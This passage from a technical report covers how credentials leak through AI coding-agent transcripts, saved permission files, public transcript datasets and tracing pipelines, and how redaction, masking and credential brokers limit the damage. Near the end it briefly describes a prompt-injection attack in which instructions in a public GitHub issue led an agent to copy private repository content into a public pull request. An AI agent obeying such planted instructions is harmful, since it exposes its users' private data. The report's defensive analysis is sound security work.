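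Kynx, another infostealer, has a module that takes "stored state" from eight tools, including Claude Code and Cursor (Expert Insights, *Kynx Infostealer Ships With Dedicated Module for Stealing Data*, 2026). Stored state could well include conversations. BlackFog (2026) found an advertisement for a third infostealer, Bee Stealer, that explicitly offers login data and chat history from both Codex and Claude. The advertisement is weak evidence of what the malware does, but it does suggest that buyers want chat histories.

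One theft of an agent's stored files has been confirmed. Hackread's *Infostealer Found Stealing OpenClaw AI Identity and Memory Files* reports that an infostealer took three important files from an OpenClaw user, including a configuration file with the victim's Gmail address and a gateway token. The malware searched the computer for promising folder names and file types and had no module made for stealing agent files. eSecurity Planet's *Infostealers Target OpenClaw AI Configuration Files* reports that this general search captured the whole OpenClaw workspace. A search like this can therefore collect transcripts even if the thief doesn't know they exist.

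No public report appears to show an attacker breaking into a system with a secret from a stolen transcript. Such a case would be hard to prove, because malware that can read a transcript can usually also read the `.env` file that the secret came from. A stolen transcript is most useful to an attacker when it contains a secret that is nowhere else on the machine, such as a production password that a colleague sent and the developer pasted into the session, or a key that somebody deleted from the project's settings but never revoked.

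### Approved commands in npm packages

Claude Code also stores secrets in a file that isn't a transcript. One of the possible answers to its permission prompts is "allow always". Suppose the agent in the database case has seen the password and wants to test it:

1. **The agent proposes a command.** It asks to run `PGPASSWORD=tulip-4471 psql -h db.example.com -U reports orders`, which logs in to the database with the password typed into the command.
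2. **The developer chooses "allow always".** Claude Code saves the exact command, password included, in `.claude/settings.local.json` inside the project folder. It can then run the command again without asking.
3. **The developer publishes the project on npm.** The npm software packs up the contents of the project folder and doesn't leave out `.claude` by default.
4. **Somebody downloads the package.** The password is in a readable text file.

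The settings file records commands but not their output. If the developer had permanently approved `echo "$DATABASE_URL"`, the file would contain only the variable's name, while the transcript would contain the password.

Lakera, which sells security for AI systems, measured how often this happens. For *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys*, it watched npm's feed of new and updated packages and checked each one, about 46,500 in total. It found the settings file in 428 packages (0.9%), and in 30 of those the file contained credentials.

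About one in 14 packages with a settings file therefore leaked something. Lakera reports one in 13 because it divides the 33 leaking files by the 428 packages, and a few packages contained more than one such file. Of all the packages Lakera checked, about one in 1,550 leaked something. The sample includes only packages published or updated during the scan, so these rates may not apply to the many older packages that nobody has touched since Claude Code came out.

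Lakera found GitHub tokens, Telegram bot tokens, and npm login details. The npm credentials are probably the most dangerous, since a thief could use them to publish a harmful new version of the package. Some files contained only passwords for test accounts on a developer's own machine. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* describes all the credentials as "live", but Lakera's account doesn't mention testing any of them, so the share that worked is unknown.

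GitHub's push protection can't stop these leaks, because the package goes from the developer's computer to npm without passing through GitHub. Developers can prevent them by adding `.claude/` to the list of files that npm leaves out, and can run `npm pack --dry-run` to see what a package will contain before publishing it. Once a credential has been published, the only safe course is to revoke it, because deprecating a version on npm doesn't delete it. When TechTalks wrote about the scan in April 2026, there was no public sign of attackers harvesting these files automatically. TechTalks also pointed out that tools for publishing Python, Ruby and Java packages can include the folder in the same way.

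### Transcripts in public repositories

Some transcripts are public because a developer chose to share them, and others because the platform shows them to everyone. Researchers have gathered three large collections of these public transcripts.

| Collection | Sessions | Repositories | How the transcripts became public |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| SpecStory exports | 14,789 | 1,441 | Developers uploaded exported files with their code |
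| SWE-chat | almost 18,000 | over 700 | Developers turned on a logging tool and uploaded its records |
| AgentLogs | 635,886 | 40,565 | GitHub displays them on public repositories |

The tool SpecStory exports an agent's chat history as text files to `.specstory/history/` inside the project folder. Tang and colleagues found these exports through GitHub's code search in April 2026 and used them to study how agents frustrate developers. Some developers may have published the files deliberately to show how they work, while others may have just committed everything in the project folder. The researchers removed sensitive personal information from the episodes they extracted, but this didn't change the original files on GitHub.

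SpecStory exports don't record everything that commands printed. Tang and colleagues had to discard some of their findings because the logs lacked the relevant tool calls or project files. A search of the exports for secrets would miss any that an agent printed during an omitted call.

SWE-chat is a dataset of agent transcripts from developers who installed Entire, a logging tool that saves transcripts in the project's Git repository. Baumann and colleagues collected the public transcripts whose licences allow redistribution. Before releasing the data, they removed names, email addresses and other personal details with one program, then API keys, login tokens and database addresses with TruffleHog. They don't report how many credentials TruffleHog removed, which would have been the closest figure yet to a count of secrets in ordinary agent sessions.

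TruffleHog missed many secrets in tests on other kinds of text, so some probably remain after the cleaning. The paper's ethics statement describes cleaning user prompts and assistant responses but doesn't mention command output, where a printed password would appear. The cleaning may well have included it, since some agents store command output in the user's turn. Either way, the researchers cleaned only their own copy, and the developers' repositories still contain whatever Entire uploaded.

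### What Entire redacts before it saves

Entire runs its own filters on each transcript before writing it to the repository. Its documentation, Entire's *Security & Privacy*, describes them in unusual detail. One filter is the scanner Betterleaks. Others look for web-style addresses that contain a password, for database connection strings, and for settings with names such as `DB_PASSWORD`. Applied to the invented database password, the published rules would give roughly these results:

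| Text in the transcript | Redacted? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `postgres://reports:tulip-4471@db.example.com/orders` | Yes | The address contains a password |
| `DB_PASSWORD=tulip-4471` | Yes | The name shows that the value is a credential |
| `postgres://reports:changeme@db.example.com/orders` | No | Entire treats `changeme` as a placeholder |
| `login failed for reports with password tulip-4471` | Probably not | The password has no known format and too little entropy |
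| `cmVwb3J0czp0dWxpcC00NDcx`, the user name and password in Base64 | Probably not | The entropy is about 3.75, below the cutoff |
| A screenshot of any of these lines | No | Entire doesn't redact images |

Entire would have caught the leak in the original example because the agent printed the whole connection string. It does worse when a program prints only the password, as error messages often do. The third row is a deliberate compromise to avoid false alarms, but some people use `changeme` as a real password.

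The entropy filter examines any run of ten or more letters and digits and redacts those that score above 4.5. A string needs at least 23 different characters to score that high, so the filter can't catch anything shorter than 23 characters. It also can't catch hexadecimal keys of any length, because 16 possible characters give a maximum score of 4. For such keys, Entire relies on its other filters to recognise the format or the name of the setting.

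Entire advises users to treat redaction as "a safety net rather than a guarantee" and to use a private repository if their transcripts may contain internal credentials. It does not redact the agent's own files, because the agent may still be writing to them. In the database case, the password would remain in the file in the developer's home directory even after being replaced with REDACTED in the repository.

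### Cloud agents whose logs are public by default

GitHub also runs agents on its own servers. A developer assigns an issue to the agent or mentions the agent in a comment, and it works on a fresh temporary machine until it opens or updates a pull request. On public repositories, GitHub shows every such session in the Agents tab.

For *AgentLogs*, Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026) downloaded these logs from repositories with at least ten stars, without needing the developers to opt in. The collection covers May 2025 to September 2026 and includes both failed and successful sessions. Its 75.6 million log entries include the prompts, the agents' reasoning, and every tool call with its result. Nearly all the sessions used GitHub's Copilot agent, so the collection provides little evidence about Claude Code or Codex on a developer's laptop.

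The Agents tab shows a shortened form of each log, but the researchers obtained the full logs through the API behind it. A developer who checks the tab for leaked secrets could therefore miss one that appears only in the full log. Anyone can now download the collection from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and those copies will remain even if the developer deletes the repository or makes it private.

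To protect privacy, Richards and colleagues kept only the user name, ID number and creation date of each account, leaving out names and email addresses. But they don't describe searching the logs for credentials or removing any. GitHub runs the sessions as GitHub Actions jobs, so its masking might hide some secrets before they reach the log, but the paper doesn't discuss this.

The sessions with non-empty logs average 45.6 tool calls, and 37.4% of the calls involve the shell. That is about 17 shell calls per session and 10.7 million in total. Some of these only fetch more output from a command that is already running, so the number of separate commands is lower.

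With so many calls, even a tiny leak rate would matter. If one shell result in 10,000 showed a secret, the collection would contain about 1,070 such results. At one in a million, it would contain about 11. Both rates are hypothetical, and the true rate could be lower than either.

### The missing rate per session

No one appears to have published a figure for how many agent sessions expose a live secret. None of the studies behind these three collections gives one, though together they cover more than 660,000 sessions. Jha and colleagues noted a lack of realistic benchmarks, and CI jobs lack them too.

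Nobody can count the leaked secrets in some other collections because the owners withheld the text where secrets would appear. Richards and colleagues mention TraceLab, which covers 4,265 conversations from 43 developers but leaves out all prompts, tool inputs and agent output. Leaving out this text is a much safer way to release transcripts than running a scanner over them.

Anyone counting the sessions that contain leaks will have to define a session. SWE-chat defines it as a whole conversation, while AgentLogs defines it as one run of the agent, so a developer who asks for a correction starts a new session within the same task. If an agent prints a password once while adding a feature and the developer then asks for two corrections, SWE-chat would record one session with a leak out of one, and AgentLogs would record one out of three.

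The closest match to a SWE-chat session is an AgentLogs task. The 363,624 AgentLogs tasks average about 78 tool calls each, which is about 70% of the average for a SWE-chat session (about 110). Comparing the two collections by session instead would suggest that cloud agents make less than half as many calls as agents on developers' own machines.

A useful count would also separate the secrets that agents printed from those that people pasted in, since the remedies differ. Researchers would need to test the secrets soon after the session, before temporary tokens expire.

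Any leak rate calculated from these public collections would probably be too low for private work on a laptop. Entire's filters remove many secrets before a transcript becomes public, and developers who know that strangers can read their sessions may take more care. Cloud agents also start on clean machines. The transcripts most likely to contain production passwords are in home directories and company systems, which outside researchers can't access.

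The companies that run the agents face fewer obstacles to measuring these leaks. Richards and colleagues cite a study in which Microsoft researchers analysed 13.5 million Copilot conversations and published only summary statistics. Researchers with such access could run a secret scanner over the logs and publish the total without releasing any transcripts. A smaller organisation could do something similar if its developers agreed to run ghosttype on their own machines, using its option to print only summary statistics. Neither method would show how many secrets were live without a further test, but either would give the first real estimate of how often an agent session leaves a credential in its transcript.

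## Tracing systems that record agent runs

A company with hundreds of developers can't easily read the transcripts on all their laptops. It can have the agents send records of their work to a central store, but this exposes any secrets in those records to more people.

Tracing systems usually record an agent's work as a trace, which describes one request or run as a set of timed steps called spans. Each span has data fields. OpenTelemetry, a free and widely used standard for producing and moving these records, works with both Claude Code and Codex.

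### One agent run as a trace

Suppose the developer in the invented database case asks Claude Code why the report can't log in. The agent runs `echo "$DATABASE_URL"` and then answers. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, Claude Code starts a span for each prompt and places the model requests and tool calls beneath it. With invented times, the trace would look like this:

```
claude_code.interaction                    15 s
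├── claude_code.llm_request                 5 s
├── claude_code.tool                        4 s
│   ├── claude_code.tool.blocked_on_user    3 s
│   └── claude_code.tool.execution          1 s
└── claude_code.llm_request                 6 s
```

In the first request, the model outputs a call to run the command. The developer takes three seconds to approve the call, and the command runs for one second. In the second request, the model receives the command's output and generates its answer.

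By default, the fields on these spans would include the model's name, the number of tokens in each request, the tool's name and the prompt's length, but none would contain the password. Claude Code also exports events, which are log entries for single occurrences such as a finished tool call, and metrics, which are running totals.

The spans then travel in three steps:

1. **Claude Code sends them out.** It exports finished spans in batches, every five seconds by default, to an address that the user or the company has set.
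2. **A collector receives them.** This is a program that can alter the records before passing them on. It's optional, since Claude Code can also send spans straight to a store.
3. **A store keeps them.** People with access can search the traces there, often on another company's servers.

If the spans contain a password, it has usually left the machine by the time a developer notices it on the screen.

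### Where a secret can enter

A secret can get into a trace at five points in a run like this one:

- **Prompt text.** The developer pastes the connection string into the question.
- **Tool arguments.** The agent types the password into a command, as in `PGPASSWORD=tulip-4471 psql`.
- **Tool results.** The agent prints the variable, and the output contains its value.
- **Error messages.** A program repeats the connection string when it fails, as MongoDB's library once did.
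- **Request headers.** The call to the model is itself a web request, with an API key in its "Authorization" line.

The first four involve text that somebody might want to read in a trace. Developers rarely have a good reason to record the key in a request header, so when one appears in a trace, it's probably because of a programming mistake.

### What OpenTelemetry records by default

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* sets out common field names for model calls and how strongly it recommends recording each one. Tools must record the type of operation and the model provider, and should record details such as token counts. If a call fails, they record a class of error, such as `timeout`, rather than the full message. The conventions have no field for request headers.

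Four fields are recorded only if someone explicitly chooses to record them: the system instructions, the messages sent to the model, the messages it returned, and the definitions of its tools. OpenTelemetry warns that both message fields are "likely to contain sensitive information". The field for messages sent to the model contains the chat history, including tool results. In the forty-request version of the database repair, a tracing tool that recorded this field in full would store the password on 35 spans.

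OpenTelemetry's conventions are still in development and have moved to a separate repository. OpenTelemetry asks existing tools to keep following the version they started with unless the user opts in to the new one, so users need to check what their own tracing library records.

OpenTelemetry also leaves protecting secrets to whoever installs it. OpenTelemetry's *Handling sensitive data* explains that the software can't determine by itself which data is sensitive, and lists credentials and session tokens as examples of sensitive data. It says the best protection is not to collect such data.

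One alternative in the guidance is to store a hash of a value, but OpenTelemetry warns that people can reverse hashes when there are few possible inputs. That applies to weak passwords as well as user numbers. The password `tulip-4471` is a common word followed by four digits. A list of 10,000 words gives only 100 million such combinations, which an ordinary computer could hash within about a minute.

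### How redaction works in the collector

Honeycomb, which sells a trace store, explains that the collector passes data through processors, which can remove secrets before the data leaves the user's own systems. Some processors delete named fields or whole spans, and others replace text that matches a pattern.

The redaction processor combines two checks. According to Splunk's *Redaction processor*, it first deletes every field that isn't on an allowed list, then masks any remaining value that matches a list of blocked patterns. Suppose a team allows the tool's name, the duration and the output, and blocks web-style addresses that contain a password:

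| Field | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name | `Bash` | Kept |
| Duration | `1 s` | Kept |
| Command | `PGPASSWORD=tulip-4471 psql` | Deleted, because the field isn't on the list |
| Output | `postgres://reports:tulip-4471@db-test.example.com/orders` | Masked, because it matches the pattern |
| Output | `login failed for reports with password tulip-4471` | Kept, because no pattern matches |

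The allowed list keeps out secrets in any format, but only for fields that the team can leave out of the trace. Output is what people most want to read when something goes wrong, so the team has to record it and rely on pattern matching to remove secrets, which has the same weaknesses as secret scanners.

An allowed list is also safer than a list of fields to delete when a new version of an agent adds fields. Claude Code's prompt event used to have the prompt text only in `prompt`, but since version 2.1.287 it has also had the text in `prompt_text`. Anthropic tells users who delete prompts by field name to list both. A rule that deleted only `prompt` would have let the text through after the update. With an allowed list, the collector would have deleted the new field until somebody added it to the list.

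Splunk lists only traces as supported by its version of the redaction processor, while OpenTelemetry describes one that also covers logs and metrics. Claude Code puts prompts and commands in both spans and events, and it sends events with the logs. A team that redacts only its traces could store the same password in its logs. Claude Code also attaches command output to a span as a separate timed entry, so it's worth testing whether redaction rules apply to it.

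As with masking in build logs, redaction in the collector doesn't change what the model receives. It doesn't change the transcript on the laptop either.

### Claude Code's content settings

Claude Code exports nothing through OpenTelemetry until somebody turns it on, and traces need a further setting because they are still a beta feature. Even then, it leaves out the content of a session unless the user sets one of these variables:

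| Setting | What it adds | Does it record the invented password? |
|---|---|---|
| `OTEL_LOG_USER_PROMPTS` | Prompt text | If the developer pasted it |
| `OTEL_LOG_ASSISTANT_RESPONSES` | The model's replies | If the model repeats it |
| `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS` | Commands, other arguments and error messages | Not from `echo "$DATABASE_URL"`, but yes if the agent types it into a command |
| `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_CONTENT` | Command output and file contents, in traces | Yes, from the output of `echo` |
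| `OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES` | The full text of each request and response | Yes, and again with later requests |

Some of these settings record more than their names suggest. If the setting for replies is missing, Claude Code uses the setting for prompts, so a company that turns on prompt logging also logs the model's replies unless it explicitly turns reply logging off. In a more detailed beta version of tracing, turning on prompt logging can also record tool results.

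Claude Code's tool content setting records output only when a tool call succeeds. When a call fails, Claude Code puts the full error message in an event if a separate setting, tool details, is on. A company that has turned off tool content to keep passwords out of its traces but left tool details on could still store a password that a program printed as it crashed.

Claude Code cuts most long content at 60 KB by default, but it exports commands in full. The cut might remove a password from a long request, but only by chance. Users can also have Claude Code write complete requests to a folder on disk, which creates another set of files to protect.

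Anthropic warns that tool arguments may contain sensitive values, and advises companies to turn on tool details only if they have approved the collector to hold such content. But its example configuration for security monitoring turns on tool details because an auditor can't read the commands without them.

Claude Code ignores variables in a project's settings files that turn on telemetry or choose its destination, and Codex ignores telemetry settings in project files too. This prevents a stranger's repository from using these files to send a developer's sessions to the stranger's server. Claude Code also withholds its telemetry variables from the commands it runs, because one of them can contain the collector's key, which the agent would otherwise expose by running `env`.

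### Codex's content settings

Codex leaves OpenTelemetry export off by default. When a user turns it on, Codex hides prompt text unless the user sets `log_user_prompt` to true, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

Codex's event for a finished tool call includes a snippet of the output, and OpenAI's example configuration has a switch for prompts but none for these snippets. The invented connection string is only 56 characters long, so a snippet could easily contain all of it. If a user only turned on export, Claude Code would leave the password out, but Codex might include it.

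OpenAI tells users to treat tool arguments and outputs as sensitive, and preferably to redact them in the collector or the security monitoring system. It also recommends sending telemetry only to collectors the user controls, and limiting who can access the data and how long it is kept.

Codex's logs deliberately include commands, arguments and outputs because OpenAI's security staff find them useful, according to *feat(otel): safe tracing* (owenlin0, 2026), a change to Codex's code. Logs and traces usually serve different purposes, so Codex has a separate destination setting for each. A company could send the logs to a small security team and the traces to a wider group of engineers.

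### Trace services that turn content on

Some companies that sell trace storage tell their customers to change cautious default settings, and customers who do so lose the protection. LangWatch's setup command for Claude Code turns on recording of prompts, tool details, tool content and full requests, because "the content is what makes a trace worth reading". Fiddler recommends recording the first three. Arize's Codex integration records prompts, tool details and tool output unless the user opts out of each.

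Fiddler's instructions also have Claude Code send its data directly to Fiddler. The data doesn't pass through a collector run by the customer first, so an unredacted password would reach Fiddler before anyone could remove it.

LangWatch has a point, since a trace without content shows how long a command took but not what it did. Still, a developer who follows one of these guides may never separately decide whether command output should leave the company. Agents' default settings are therefore weak evidence of what companies store.

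### Two incidents in 2026

LiteLLM, a proxy that passes requests from applications to model providers, had a fault that put credentials into traces. LiteLLM's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how this happened:

1. A customer added a guardrail, a check that runs on each request.
2. The guardrail returned the whole request as its result, including the "Authorization" header with the API key.
3. LiteLLM recorded the result without removing the header.
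4. The key appeared in readable form in LiteLLM's spending logs, and could appear in a field of an OpenTelemetry trace.

LiteLLM rated the fault as high severity and fixed it in version 1.82.3. It advised customers to replace any credentials that might have been exposed. It doesn't know how long the fault existed and doesn't say how many keys were exposed.

The key was in the field for guardrail results, so a setting that hides prompts might not have prevented this leak. A list of allowed fields that left out this one would have removed the key from the traces. A pattern that matches the "Authorization" line might also have caught the key, if the team had thought to look for request headers.

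In the other incident, Braintrust, a company that sells tracing and testing for AI applications, discovered on 4 May 2026 that somebody had gained access to one of its Amazon cloud accounts. It locked the account and told customers to replace their API keys, according to Paganini (2026), in *Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks*.

The keys at risk were ones that customers had given Braintrust so that it could call AI models for them, so even a customer whose traces contained no secrets would have had to replace its keys. Jaime Blasco of the security company Nudge Security told SecurityWeek that every such tool a company adopts becomes a "credential warehouse". The description fits the stored keys, and it would also fit the traces if they contained many secrets.

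There appears to be no published measurement of how many traces contain secrets. LiteLLM gives no count for its incident, and the keys in the Braintrust incident didn't come from traces. A measurement should count affected traces rather than spans, because a full record of the forty-request repair would have the same password on 36 spans.

### What full traces are good for

Companies have good reasons to keep the content of agent runs, such as investigating security alerts. OpenAI (2026) logs prompts when its own staff use Codex. Its ordinary security software can report that an agent started an unusual process, but not what the developer had asked for. An AI agent that sorts these alerts therefore checks the Codex logs for the request and passes its analysis to the security team, to help them tell an attack from a harmless mistake. But a password in a tool result could then enter this second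 agent's context window.

Full traces also help diagnose ordinary faults, and Honeycomb warns that filtering sensitive data can make this harder. In the database case, a trace with only the default fields would show that the agent ran a command for one second, but not that the connection string had the wrong server address.

If only the password in a connection string is masked, an engineer who reads `postgres://reports:****@db-test.example.com/orders` can still spot a wrong username, host or database name. The mask hides something useful only if the password itself is wrong, and the engineer can then check it where the company stores its passwords. Cases in which no rule recognises the secret are harder, because the team must either store the whole output or delete it.

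Claude Code has separate settings for recording commands and their output, so a team can record only the commands. A security team could then search for commands such as `env` or `echo "$DATABASE_URL"` and replace the passwords they had probably printed, without storing most of those passwords. The records would still include any password that the agent typed into a command or that appeared in an error message. To get a similar result with Codex, a team would have to configure its collector to remove the output snippets.

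## Removing secrets before they reach the model

Masking secrets in a build log or a trace collector changes only the record, after the model has received the text. A program can also filter a command's output before the harness sends it to the model. *SlotGuard*, a July 2026 paper by Xia and Park of the University of Illinois, describes and tests such a filter.

The paper starts from the process listing that put an Azure OpenAI key into an agent's transcript. Somebody had started one of the listed programs with a command of this form, where the dots stand for the key:

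`AZURE_OPENAI_KEY="${AZURE_OPENAI_KEY:-…}" uv run python experiment.py`

The agent was debugging and had no apparent need for the key, but the model provider received it with the rest of the listing.

### How SlotGuard works

SlotGuard runs on the developer's own machine, preferably inside the harness. Suppose it is running in the invented database case when the agent enters `echo "$DATABASE_URL"`:

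1. **SlotGuard finds the password.** Its rules cover known key formats and places where secrets tend to appear, such as "Authorization" lines, fallback values in shell commands, and web-style addresses that contain a password.
2. **It makes up a substitute.** It replaces `tulip-4471` with a random string of the same form, such as `qxbme-8306`, and stores the pair in a table on the machine.
3. **The harness sends the altered output.** The model receives a connection string that looks normal but contains a false password.
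4. **SlotGuard links later mentions.** If the password turns up again inside a longer string, or in pieces, SlotGuard tries to connect it to the entry in the table.
5. **It restores the real password locally.** If the model writes `PGPASSWORD=qxbme-8306 psql`, SlotGuard supplies the real password when the command runs, without adding it to the text that goes to the model.

Xia and Park measure what reaches the provider. The transcript on disk could still contain secrets if the harness saves the output before SlotGuard alters it.

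SlotGuard also hides details that identify a person or organisation but don't grant access to anything. It would change `/Users/alice/acme/legal/layoff_bob.pdf` to `[REPO_ROOT_1]/legal/[SENSITIVE_DOC_1].pdf`, which still shows the model that the file is a PDF in the legal folder. It treats host names similarly, which could hinder the database repair. The fault there was the word "test" in the server's address, so a model that received only a label for the server might not find the fault.

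### Leaks in the planted-secret test

Xia and Park planted 852 fake credentials in 200 synthetic sessions and counted how many a provider could still read or piece together. They compared SlotGuard with typed placeholders, labels such as `API_KEY` that name the kind of value they replace.

| Method | Credentials leaked | Sessions with a leak |
|---|---:|---:|
| No protection | 100% | 100% |
| Typed placeholders | 23.5% | 100% |
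| Realistic substitutes, without linking | 23.5% | 100% |
| SlotGuard | 0% | 0% |

The 23.5% is 200 of the 852 credentials, one per session, and all 200 appeared in pieces. So the placeholders hid every secret that appeared whole, even though Xia and Park argue that such tools can miss keys inside process listings. Realistic substitutes prevented no additional leaks by themselves. SlotGuard did better in this test only because it linked the pieces. How much that matters in practice depends on how often real output splits a secret, which the test can't measure.

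The zero result also depends on SlotGuard's rules covering the kinds of secrets that were planted. *Teaching Code Agents to Ask Without Leaking Private Code* (2026) warns that scoring a filter with its own detector brings the measured leak close to zero whatever the filter does. Xia and Park avoided this mistake by scoring against a list of planted values. Still, people who write both the rules and the test secrets may overlook the same formats in each.

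*NovaFabric* (2026) describes a system for recording agent runs, with a filter that recognises 14 fixed key formats. The filter missed a token that the researchers had planted in a different format. They attributed the miss to the test, and withdrew an earlier claim of perfect recall because the scenarios behind it had never tested redaction. Direct tests then confirmed that the filter works for three of the 14 formats. The researchers are right that the test didn't show a fault in the mechanism, but a fixed list would often miss a company's own passwords and internal tokens for the same reason.

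Xia and Park don't claim that SlotGuard finds every secret. They haven't tried it on real company transcripts, compared it with commercial scanners, or tested it against an attacker trying to work out the hidden values. It failed on one of 24 deliberately difficult inputs, a path to the administrator's private SSH key that it should have rejected. It also can't stop a prompt injection from sending data out. If an injected command contains the false password, SlotGuard could supply the real one when the command runs.

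Removing secrets this way is fast enough to be practical. The rules take about 14 microseconds per turn, and an optional local model that looks for sensitive names the rules miss takes about three quarters of a second.

### What redaction costs an agent

Hiding text from a model can stop it from completing a task. Xia and Park gave four models the same 200 tasks with different kinds of redaction. "Generic redaction" replaces each value with a bare label such as `PATH`.

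| Model | No redaction | Generic redaction | Typed placeholders | SlotGuard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 2.5% | 38.5% | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 2.5% | 20.5% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 2.5% | 21.5% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.5% | 2.5% | 31.5% | 93.5% |

With generic redaction, each model completed only five of the 200 tasks. If every file in a project is called `PATH`, a model can't specify which one to open.

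But this is the effect of hiding file paths along with secrets, so it is weak evidence of how much hiding passwords alone would hurt performance. In another test, built from a benchmark of simulated office work, all 160 tasks were about choosing the right path. Generic redaction cut success to zero for all four models, while SlotGuard kept it between 87.5% and 95%. An agent can probably still do most of its work if it can read every path and only the password in a connection string is masked.

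The closest evidence on secrets comes from a test of one small model on 12 tasks. The model completed ten tasks with realistic substitutes and six with them switched off. Twelve tasks are too few to show much more than that realistic substitutes may help.

Placeholders work better when the model doesn't have to act on the hidden value. *BodhiPromptShield* (2026) tested typed placeholders on 200 tasks involving personal information. They scored 2.21 out of 3 for helpfulness, clearly more than a rival method that leaked equally often. A model can write a sensible email about a person without knowing their name, but it needs some usable form of a file's path to open the file.

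*RedacBench* (2026) reports much greater losses from redaction. One of its methods removed 80.9% of the sensitive statements from a set of texts but kept only 37.6% of the harmless information. In that test, models had to rewrite prose so that it no longer conveyed certain facts. Redacting secrets should lose far less harmless information, because a key is a single string that a program can remove without changing the words around it.

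Redaction can also damage code. In *Cursor Cloud is redacting environment variable values found in code*, a bug report on Cursor's forum, a user describes cloud agents that began replacing values with `[REDACTED]` on lines unrelated to their tasks. The user had marked an ordinary configuration setting as a secret. Cursor's staff explained that the model received the marker instead of the value when it read the file, and might then have written the marker back. They later said they had fixed the fault.

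A realistic substitute could be worse than `[REDACTED]` if the harness didn't restore the real value, because a reviewer is much less likely to notice a plausible but wrong password in the file.

### Which established protections carry over

Filters like SlotGuard are new, but most teams already protect their code and logs in other ways. Some of these protections work just as well for secrets leaked in an agent's transcript.

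| Protection | Does it carry over? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning after the fact | Partly | The scan can find the secret, but the provider already has a copy |
| Blocking before publication | Partly | It can keep a transcript from becoming public, but not from reaching the provider |
| Masking registered values | Yes, if it runs before the model receives the output | The secret never enters the conversation |
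| Revoking and replacing secrets | Yes | It disables every copy at once |
| Short-lived credentials | Yes | Most copies outlast the secret |
| Narrow permissions | Yes | They limit what anyone can do with a copy |
| Short retention | Partly | It deletes only some of the copies |

A nightly scan of transcripts will find a printed password hours after the agent has finished, when the model provider has already received it. The scan is still worthwhile because the owner learns which secret to revoke, though scanners that do well on source code can miss secrets in stored transcripts.

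GitHub's push protection works because a commit stays private until somebody uploads it. A filter can similarly check a transcript when a developer shares it or a tool exports it. Mistral's *Data redaction* describes a filter for traces that by default runs on the user's machine before the data leaves, and calls it "a safety net, not a guarantee". But an agent's output goes to the model provider long before anyone publishes it.

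Blocking secrets could help more at the chat box. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* recommends detecting keys that users paste into a prompt and offering to store them securely instead. This would help protect users who paste a whole `.env` file into a conversation, which masking command output can't do.

Masking can protect a transcript better than it protects a build log, because the harness can mask secrets before the output reaches the model. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025) describes this approach in OpenHands, an open-source toolkit for building agents. Its shell tool checks each command for the names of registered secrets, gives the command only the secrets it mentions, and replaces their values in the output with a fixed marker. If the team had registered `DATABASE_URL`, the model would have received the marker instead of the password.

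*Secrets & Network* describes "runtime secrets" for Cursor's cloud agents. Cursor removes the values of these secrets from tool results, transcripts, commits and commit messages. The secrets remain ordinary environment variables inside the agent's machine, so a person who opens its terminal can still read them.

Like masking in CI, this misses secrets that nobody has registered, and it can miss values that a program has altered. Probably nobody would have registered a fallback key typed into the command that started an experiment. Masking a command's output also doesn't stop the command from sending the secret to another server, because the command receives the real value.

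Revoking a secret makes every copy useless at once, whether in the transcript, at the provider or in a trace store, so nobody needs to know where the copies are. But it has to be revoked at the service that issued it. In *Cloud Agent Secrets*, a post on Cursor's forum, justincarlson reported that new agents kept receiving secrets after the user had deleted them from Cursor's settings. The user had to replace the keys at the identity provider, and Cursor's staff agreed that this was the right decision.

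Replacing a key needn't interrupt work. OpenHands, for example, can change a secret mid-conversation without restarting the agent. Noticing the leak is harder. Most of the secrets GitGuardian found in public code in 2022 still worked in 2026, and a private transcript gets far less attention than a public repository.

Short-lived credentials expire even if nobody notices that they leaked. Suppose an agent prints a one-hour token ten minutes after receiving it. The token works for another 50 minutes, while Claude Code keeps the transcript for 30 days by default. A thief who copied the transcript at a random moment in those 30 days would have about a 0.1% chance of getting a working token. An attacker who is already influencing the agent through prompt injection has much better odds, because the token is still valid during the session.

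Cursor recommends short-lived tokens over stored keys for cloud services and internal systems, but many tools don't support them. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, which connect models to outside tools. In that analysis, 53% of the servers relied on permanent API keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth, which can issue short-lived tokens.

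Narrow permissions limit the damage a leaked secret can do while it still works. The `reports` account in the database case only needs to read orders. If it can do nothing else, a thief with the password could copy the orders but not change or delete them. Ganesan describes a 2025 attack in which somebody put malicious instructions in a public GitHub issue. An agent that read the issue copied material from private repositories into a public pull request, using a single token that gave it access to every repository its user could open.

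Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* argues against relying on narrow permissions alone, because limiting a token assumes that Claude can't do much with it, and this assumption gets weaker as Claude improves. That is a reason to add other protections while keeping tokens narrow.

Keeping data for a shorter time helps with the copies a team controls, but not with a secret that somebody has already copied elsewhere. Retention settings vary widely between products. Cursor keeps its cloud agents' conversations indefinitely by default, and only some enterprise customers can have it delete them after 90 days. Users can delete a conversation, but not the saved copies of the virtual machine's disk, which expire after 90 days without use, so a password that a command wrote to a file on that disk could outlast the conversation.

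### How credential brokers work

All these protections are designed for agents that can access the secret. A credential broker makes that access unnecessary. It is a program outside the agent's environment that stores the secrets and makes authenticated requests for the agent.

Docker, which makes software for running programs in isolated environments, includes a broker in its sandboxes for coding agents. Docker's *Manage credentials* explains how it works. Suppose an agent wants to open a pull request on GitHub:

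1. **The sandbox contains a placeholder.** Where a program would normally find the GitHub token, it finds a harmless value such as `proxy-managed`.
2. **The agent sends its request.** The request goes to GitHub's API without a working token.
3. **A proxy on the developer's machine intercepts it.** The proxy runs outside the sandbox and checks whether it has a credential for that address.
4. **The proxy adds the real token.** It overwrites the "Authorization" line and forwards the request over an encrypted connection.
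5. **GitHub's answer goes back to the agent.**

If the agent's environment holds a placeholder instead of the real token, running `env` while debugging prints only the placeholder. The harness then has no token to send to the model provider, so later filters don't have to detect one.

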